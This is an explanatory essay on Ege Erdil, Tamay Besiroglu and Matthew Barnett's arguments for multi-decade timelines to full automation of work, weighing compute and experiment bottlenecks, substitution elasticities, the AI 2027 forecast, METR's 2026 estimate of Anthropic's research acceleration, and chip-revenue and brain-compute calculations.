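# Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues on the physical limits to automating all work

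## Who are these researchers, and what do they predict?

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett are AI forecasters who in 2025 founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They expect AI to take over essentially every job and to bring economic growth far faster than any on record, but they expect this to take much longer than most people in the AI field do. Their reasons are largely physical. They argue that AI that thinks well still needs chips, experiments, real-world data, and eventually factories and robots before it can transform an economy, and that these take years to build up.

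Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development and forecasts its course. Besiroglu co-founded it. A company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle also lists posts for Besiroglu at MIT, and for both Besiroglu and Barnett at the forecasting platform Metaculus. Mechanize, which the three announced in April 2025, builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent attempts tasks and learns from a grader's scores. The company's first target is software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Its customers are leading AI labs, according to SignalBase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round*. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* dates the $9.1 million round to April 2026, at a valuation of $500 million.

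The launch upset people who had thought of Epoch as a neutral or safety-minded organization. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the news all but confirmed that Epoch's research had contributed directly to work on frontier AI.

The three founders have money at stake. Mechanize sells training material for agents, so it gains if labs believe that agents are bad at ordinary office work and that better environments would fix this, which is close to what the founders argue. Their late dates are harder to explain by commercial interest, since a startup selling automation gains little by telling investors that the finished product is 20 years away. Erdil also predicted an even later date in 2023, well before the company existed.

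Their views aren't Epoch's either. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil noted that many others at Epoch expected AI to arrive much sooner. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a March 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett placed themselves roughly at opposite ends of opinion within the group, with Erdil the most cautious and Barnett among the most bullish.

### The forecasts

Erdil mainly predicts when remote work will be fully automated, meaning that AI can do every task that people now do through a computer. Other figures are for economic growth, which usually comes later. Some of these figures come from an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he is an investor in Mechanize.

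| Forecaster | Stated | Target | Median forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI that could do any job that could in principle be remote | about 40 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil | March 2025 | the same | about 30 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil | March 2025 | US or world growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | about 35 years | Erdil and Barnett |
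| Barnett | March 2025 | the same | 10 to 15 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| Barnett | March 2025 | growth above 30% a year | about 20 years, maybe slightly more | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does | around 2045 | Patel |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | the same | five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil | Patel |
| Erdil | April 26, 2025 | full automation of remote work | about 20 years, with about a 30% chance within 10 | Erdil |

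Erdil's estimate fell from about 30 years to about 20 within a month, for what looks like nearly the same milestone, and the April essay gives no reason for the change. These are rough estimates, so a difference of a few years between two of them probably means little.

Erdil had earlier shortened his forecast from 40 years to 30 because two of his 2023 expectations had come to look too slow. He had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought the leading labs might need ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by March 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029. He gave the revenue miss far more weight because he sees revenue as a sign of how much useful work AI is doing. Besiroglu set a higher bar in the interview with Patel, saying that OpenAI revenue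 of $100 billion a year would barely change his forecast, while $500 billion would change it a lot.

Barnett argued to Erdil that if every revision makes the date earlier, a forecaster can predict the next revision and should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. That is a fair point, but his first guess, before he had studied AI, was around 200 years until economic growth of 30% a year, and every revision since has made the date earlier.

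None of the three seems to have published a new date in 2026. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a secondhand account of a *New York Times* interview, gives the founders' range for automating all labor as 10 to 30 years. This is consistent with the 2025 figures but doesn't narrow them.

### One change among many

Besiroglu objects to the phrase "intelligence explosion". In the interview with Patel, he compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did get much more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, people moved into cities, and growth came from all of these together. He expects very smart AI to be one part of a similarly broad transformation.

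The trio therefore emphasizes broad automation, the spread of AI through most of the economy's jobs, rather than its use in research alone. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has popularized the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Barnett finds it misleading because most spending in an economy goes to ordinary work, such as extracting resources, organizing people, and making and maintaining things. Biological researchers, for example, earn a tiny share of all wages, so automating their jobs would directly replace only a tiny share of work.

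One can reply that research is worth far more than researchers earn, because everyone benefits from a discovery but few people pay for it. Erdil doubts that the gap is so large, and Barnett adds that an AI company couldn't collect those wider benefits, so it would have little reason to use its computing power to pursue them. Barnett's argument seems right for biology but is much less convincing for research on AI itself, because a company that finds a better method can sell a better model.

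The trio use Moravec's paradox to explain why ordinary work would be the hard part to automate. The paradox is the observation that machines can easily do much of what people find hard, but struggle with much of what people find easy. The usual explanation is that natural selection improved how animals see, move, handle objects and act sensibly when things change over a very long time, so human skill in these areas is already close to optimal and hard to match. Natural selection did not act on skill at chess or algebra, so people are clumsy at them and machines can surpass people quickly.

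Erdil and Barnett turn this into a rough test based on how much people differ at a skill. Small differences suggest that evolution refined the skill, which makes it harder to automate, and large ones suggest that it didn't. In chess, computers needed something like 100,000 times more computing power, together with better software, to get from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. We wouldn't expect people to differ that much in how much food they need or how well they assemble IKEA furniture. Erdil calls this pattern a tendency with counterexamples. The test also only ranks tasks by difficulty and doesn't predict how long the hard ones will take to automate.

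As evidence that they were still far off in early 2025, Erdil pointed to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had read many guides to the game and could have told a stuck player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played, it wandered there for two or three days. Erdil made a similar point about office work. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but hardly anyone's job consists of booking flights, and stringing many such steps together as circumstances change is a separate skill.

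Besiroglu offered a way to estimate when all work could be automated. Over the previous decade, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a major new competence had appeared about every three years, first in games, then in language, then in reasoning and code. Models still lacked several others, including staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and handling images and sound as fluently as people do. Training compute could grow by perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output.

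Patel objected that reasoning had also looked like a deep problem until a small amount of extra training on top of an existing language model solved it, and that agency might be solved the same way. Besiroglu replied that the last step looks easy only because of the years of work on hardware, data and engineering that preceded it. Both points seem correct to methodical forecasters on either side. The number of missing competences depends heavily on how they are divided, so this argument supports "probably more than a few years" better than it supports 2045.

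### Late, but inevitable

None of this means that human workers will always be needed. Erdil thinks it quite plausible that, once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will pay for more chips, data and research, which will raise output further. This would lead to explosive growth of about 30% a year or more. Barnett is a little less sure that growth would be explosive. He put the chance at 70 or 80%, even assuming AI that is cheap to run and as good as people at everything.

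Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and call full automation inevitable and desirable. They start from the claim that prerequisites determine the order in which people discover technologies. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working an ocean apart, found the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, street grids and standing armies after more than 10,000 years of separation.

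The essay argues that societies can't give up a technology that brings a large, quick advantage and has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They can give up nuclear power because coal and gas work about as well. AI would be like nuclear weapons in this respect, because a country that abstained would fall far behind. Companies also wouldn't stop at tools that assist workers. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. AI would therefore serve as an assistant only while its abilities remained limited.

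The history is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. It is weaker evidence about what governments could do together, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell, and most countries have gone without nuclear weapons. The founders treat human cloning as the one apparent counterexample and answer that its advantages would take decades to show. They also concede that societies may be able to delay or regulate AI, which is a significant concession because most of the argument is about timing. The essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, favors getting AI sooner for the sake of cures, longer lives and material abundance.

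### AI 2027 and its current dates

The best-known opposing forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published the same month Mechanize launched. It is a detailed story in which AI automates coding, then AI research as a whole. The automated researchers produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at essentially everything, which then builds a robot economy. In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027.

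That stretch depends on something close to a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Erdil gave this about a 10% chance in the decade from April 2025, mainly because he expects experiments and data to run short. It would count as a singularity only if algorithmic progress ran ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

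The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario's events, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and others on the team had dates in the later 2020s or early 2030s. That is why Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, said that a detailed story is more useful to examine than a vague one but less likely to come true.

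Their forecast dates have since moved both later and earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

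The large change came on November 10, 2026. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the original scenario. In Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of so much acceleration by then had been less than 4%.

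All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They wrote quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the conclusion.

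In April 2025, Erdil gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance by 2035. The AI 2027 authors now give automation of all white-collar work, a very similar target, at least a 30% chance by the end of next year. Much of the difference comes from one disagreement over whether AI can keep speeding up its own research without matching growth in chips and experiments.

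## Could AI speed up research without more chips and experiments?

In a software-only singularity, better algorithms would let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Erdil expects this loop to stall. He argues that a researcher's job is nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general, that finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought, and that many of the most important algorithms help only at large scale. But he calls these arguments "not very strong". If they fail, he thinks a singularity is about as likely as not, which is partly why he still gives it a 10% chance overall.

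### Automating the researcher

In the Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that research jobs involve more than writing code and reasoning about results. People in AI often picture research as those two tasks, which AI could already do fairly well in 2025. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett guessed that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, such as writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They conclude that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do a large share of ordinary jobs.

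AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so medical science is a poor guide to it. The essay's other point applies better to AI researchers, who also have to run long projects, work with colleagues and decide what is worth trying.

AI might speed up research a lot before it can do the whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to AI 2027, consider an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer, only much faster and in many copies. Coding might then go 100 times faster, while people would still choose the experiments and wait for them to run. They guess that overall algorithmic progress would go about five times faster, because teams could use smaller experiments, catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early. They accept that experiments are a bottleneck, but disagree with Erdil about how much experiments limit progress.

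### When only one input grows

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine when the elasticity of substitution between them is constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is research output, $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research effort by people or AI, $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. The inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$ when $\sigma$ equals 1.

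Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI raises research effort 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is $1/(0.5 + 0.5/1000)$, or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At an elasticity of 2, output is $(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{1000})^2$, or about 266.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the effort | Output with unlimited effort |
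|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

If progress is proportional to research output, these numbers measure the speed of progress. With a ceiling of 2, AI research would continue, but at most twice as fast until the company got more chips.

Whitfill and Wu find that when the elasticity is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off runaway progress. When the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Besiroglu told Patel that estimates of this from several kinds of software are ambiguous, even if one generously assumes that research needs only thought.

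Erdil's own test requires less than a true runaway, only a tenfold speed-up for a few months. In the example above, an elasticity of about 0.83 would be enough. So Erdil could lose the bet even if compute and research effort are complements.

### What is the elasticity?

In the broad automation essay, Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research. They instead use Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they write, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They add that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with better code libraries and recently with language models, and that this has not caused an explosion. Both comparisons are loose, because factory workers and machines may combine quite differently from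 ideas and experiments, and the earlier tools left most of the thinking to people.

Besiroglu offered evidence from the history of software. Traditional software has become roughly 30% more efficient each year, close to the pace of hardware. In AI, both experimental compute and software efficiency have recently grown about three- to fourfold a year. Several major advances were also ways of using hardware better, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which allowed more computation to run in parallel. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a focused lab can beat one that has more chips but wastes them. He is right, but this also means that the historical pattern is weak evidence of how strong the complementarity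 is.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If labs respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes. In this version of the test, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, far above the threshold of 1.

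They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Frontier models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

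I would not put much weight on either number. Labs don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute everywhere, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make its estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently.

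Theoretical work since then has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor and compute for experiments, training and running models as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of experimental compute would prevent an intelligence explosion.

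### Asking the researchers

Patel thought the obvious approach was to ask AI researchers. He cited a survey in which Kokotajlo asked them how much they would slow down with one thirtieth of their compute. Patel first said they expected to make a third of their normal progress. A moment later he gave a very different result for the same survey, saying that with a tenth of the compute, progress would fall by only a third.

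The original seems to be an informal Slack poll in *Takeoff Forecast*, which asked about working with a tenth of the compute. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 0.6 times their normal speed, ranging from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because they suspected that researchers at the frontier rely more on compute. They then extrapolated to 0.22 for one thirtieth of the compute, which the poll had not asked about.

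They wanted the 0.22 figure because researchers who think 30 times faster have one thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives progress about seven times faster. Their adjustments tightened the bottleneck, since extrapolating from the unadjusted 0.6 would give progress about 14 times faster. They then allowed for 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the company's best, and reduced the estimate because copies would share blind spots, which gave progress about 25 times faster.

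Erdil objected that individual researchers can't know what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less compute, because someone with few chips still benefits from discoveries made by people with many. Besiroglu added that companies rarely scale up one input without the other, so even the labs' internal records might not settle the question.

The closest thing to a better survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who imagined that every employee had 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, a small gain from 900 times as much thinking. But compute keeps growing at its usual rate in their scenario, so these aren't estimates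 for a fixed stock of chips. Forethought also acknowledges that its small sample leaned toward people who expect fast progress.

### Algorithms that only work at scale

Some techniques help large models much more than small ones. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, though it works on GPT-4. If much software progress is like this, it partly reflects growth in compute and would slow without that growth.

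Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. Forecasters often estimate the strength of the loop by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In many models, a result above 1 means an explosion. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text) makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the design but measures the benefit only after scaling up 1,000-fold, the company will credit the algorithm with a fourfold gain that it could not have achieved with fixed compute.

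Davidson argues that companies probably measure much more often, perhaps comparing this year's algorithms with last year's after compute has grown about threefold. The bias would then be modest. This is a reasonable answer to the measurement problem, but Davidson is guessing how labs measure, and asks them to publish the data. It also doesn't answer Erdil's separate point that researchers may need large experiments to discover such algorithms.

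### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

In 2025 all this was mostly hypothetical, but by late 2026 outsiders had evidence from inside a leading lab. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and used internal data and about 15 interviews with employees to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. It estimated that, on well-specified tasks, progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

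Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

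If METR is right, Erdil was wrong about something important. In April 2025 he did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, but AI has sped up AI research while people still do most other work. That speedup also weakens the argument from the difficulty of a researcher's job. AI may still be unable to do the whole job before it can do most remote work, but it can evidently speed up research without doing the whole job.

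The finding is less damaging to the argument about experiments. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so one doubling is only 30% of the way there on a logarithmic scale. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because METR measured overall progress and Erdil's test concerns algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that training compute supplied about half of past progress. If so, and if compute's contribution continued at its old pace, algorithmic progress must have tripled for the total to double, which is still less than halfway to tenfold on the same scale. A doubling is also possible even at an elasticity of 0.5, where the ceiling in the worked example is 2.

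Anthropic may also have used more chips for research as it accelerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company will give them several times more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. When both grow by the same factor, labor gets 55% of the credit, which lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If this inference is right, Anthropic's research labor and compute grew together, much as Erdil would expect.

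Others see the start of runaway acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the elasticity. A five- or sixfold speed-up while research compute barely grew would be strong evidence against Erdil, whereas a speed-up that rose only as fast as research compute would support him. METR found no bottleneck over the next year, but this doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because Anthropic can add chips during that year.

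In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. This evidence weakens the claim that better algorithms help only if training runs keep getting larger. It also suggests that training compute accounted for less than half of progress, in which case the speed-up in algorithms would be closer to twofold than threefold.

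But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because a lab can use enormous amounts of compute to find out how to train a fairly small final model. Kaplan's statements therefore support Erdil's argument about experiments but weaken his argument about scale.

### The rest of science

Erdil and Barnett make a similar case about science in general, starting with the sources of past economic growth. US output per unit of labor grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, meaning growth that more labor and capital don't explain.

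The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private R&D with about 0.2 of the 1.9 points. Erdil and Barnett use a separate estimate to credit public R&D with about another 0.2, so R&D accounts for roughly 20% of the total. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

They also estimate that 1% more labor would raise output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The US economy spends about 20 times more on labor in general than on labor for R&D. So they expect a company with capable AI to put most of it into ordinary work. They concede that AI used only to automate R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which would be enormous by normal standards.

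A good reply to the growth accounting is that R&D's share of past growth depends on how much research people actually did, and nobody has ever increased research effort 1,000-fold in a few years. The essay's figures imply that 1% more R&D raises output by about 0.12%. If this relationship held over the whole range, 1,000 times as much R&D would more than double output. Erdil and Barnett also consider an assumption less favorable to their argument, that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity. The 0.12% then becomes 0.3%, and output would rise about eightfold. The relationship probably wouldn't hold over so large a range, because laboratories and equipment would run short, but that is an argument about bottlenecks and doesn't follow from the 20% figure.

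Patel's simpler objection was that the world differs from 1750 mainly because of inventions. Erdil replied that it also has more accumulated capital, and Besiroglu said that invention and construction happen together. Nobody 20 years ago had a design for the solar panels of 2025. Manufacturers improved their panels by learning from production and using better materials as other industries developed them. Edison's basic idea for the light bulb was simple, since anything hot enough glows. But he had to test many filaments to find one that was bright and durable, and then build power plants and lines because homes had no electricity.

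These examples show that thinking wasn't enough for people, but much smarter and faster minds might need fewer attempts. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, whose median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. Choosing better experiments would by itself make a 3.25-fold difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better at this than the best humans.

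I think this is the best reply to the whole argument, because the formula holds experimental compute constant, but researchers need information from experiments. If AI learned ten times as much from each hour of chip time, the effect would be the same as giving the company ten times the chips, and the ceiling would also rise tenfold. We don't know how much more there is to learn from an average experiment. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that many people already choose well.

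There is less room for this outside computing. Another interviewee said that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need real-world data, which arrives much more slowly than AI could think. That researcher would use much of the extra thinking to design laboratories that produce results sooner. A brilliant Edison might test five filaments instead of thousands, but would still need to leave the bulbs on to see how long they lasted, or find a reliable way to wear them out faster.

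## How much computing power would it take to replace remote workers?

If AI needs more chips as well as better algorithms, the date of full automation depends partly on how fast the world can add computing power. In April 2025 Erdil made two rough estimates of the timing. One extends the growth in spending on AI chips, and the other compares the chips' computing power with that of human brains. Both led him to expect full automation of remote work in decades rather than years.

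### Following Nvidia's revenue

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil looked for an economic trend to extrapolate. He chose the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to most of the industry.

Erdil then estimated how much jobs that people can do from home pay worldwide. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, so they pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US. The US produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

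If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a steady percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023, annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. He settled on a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years.

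Erdil cites the dot-com boom as a precedent for a slowdown. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion a year to $800 billion. He estimates that it has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. One industry can't show how fast another will slow down, but this one does show that a decade of annual doubling doesn't guarantee that the doubling will continue.

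So far the slowdown hasn't come. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Annualized revenue therefore grew by almost $60 billion a quarter over that year, about three times the straight-line pace. The table applies Erdil's method to the new revenue figure, but the November 2026 calculations and the 26-year figure are not his.

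| Starting point | Doublings left to $20 trillion | One doubling a year | Each doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 7 | 7 to 8 years | about 26 years |
| November 2026 | about 5.4 | about 5.5 years | about 14 years |

The steady path still ends around 2032, but the slowing path now ends around 2040 instead of 2051. This is mostly because the new calculation again allows a year for the next doubling, even though growth on Erdil's original path would have slowed by then. He wrote that the exact 30% figure didn't matter, since any slowdown would give a forecast of several decades. That no longer holds, because getting even 20 years from the November figure would require growth to slow by nearly 40% with each doubling.

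The revenue target matters even more than the slowdown, and it depends on how much AI workers would cost. Erdil assumes that AI able to do all remote work will cost about as much as the people it replaces. If it cost a tenth as much, the same work would require revenue of $2 trillion, which is only about two doublings away. But customers would buy far more work at a lower price, and Nvidia receives only part of what they spend on AI.

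### Comparing chips with brains

In his other calculation, Erdil assumed that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He took the brain to perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so the world's 8 billion brains together perform roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. An H100, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a standard unit, also performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so by his estimate one chip has roughly the computing power of one brain.

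Erdil expected a dollar to buy about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in 20 years, and allowed for spending of $10 trillion a year on data centers, which he called generous. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives the computing power running at any moment:

$$\frac{3\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP per dollar}\times10^{13}\ \text{dollars per year}}{3.2\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}}\approx10^{26}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

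That is about ten times the total for human brains, so Erdil took it as a reasonable default for the point at which AI would overtake people in economic importance. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips provided about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, equivalent to only about 4 million brains.

Erdil's price assumption now looks cautious. A $30,000 H100 that runs for three years performs about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar, ignoring the cost of electricity and buildings, so his assumption implies a hundredfold improvement in 20 years, or about 26% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* found that performance per dollar had grown by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would produce a hundredfold improvement in 11 or 12 years. But three years is a short record, and most of the gain came when buyers switched to one new generation of chips.

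The assumption about brains is much less certain than the price of chips. When Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, the brain comparison gave about 100,000, around 500 times fewer than Epoch's own method. Epoch added that AI still couldn't do many of the tasks people do. Current models may need much less computing power than a brain for the work they can already do, and more for the rest.

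### Would AI workers be cheap and fast?

Erdil expects AI's advantage to shrink as it takes on harder tasks. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at agentic work such as that done by OpenAI's research assistant Deep Research. This is Moravec's paradox applied to costs, since the last tasks to be automated would be those that human brains do most efficiently. AI agents also use a lot of computing power because they generate so much text as they reason about each step.

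Later evidence supports him on the cost of agents. A Stanford study reported by Quartz (2026) found that agentic coding uses 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. An agent may call the model dozens of times for one request, and each time the model rereads everything that has happened so far. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

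But tasks that are expensive when AI can first do them may become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year. More recently, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this price had fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over the past three years. At that rate, an AI worker that cost as much as a person when it first became capable of the job would cost a thirteenth as much a year later.

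This is probably the strongest objection to both of Erdil's calculations. He says only that AI will *initially* be about as expensive as people, and at these rates the initial period would be short. But prices may fall more slowly for long, messy office work. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, the kinds of task where machines should improve fastest under Moravec's paradox.

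Erdil also estimated that in early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. The world then had a few million H100 equivalents, and the industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year. Revenue per H100 equivalent had stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable. Erdil saw no reason to expect it to rise dramatically before AI automated the whole economy.

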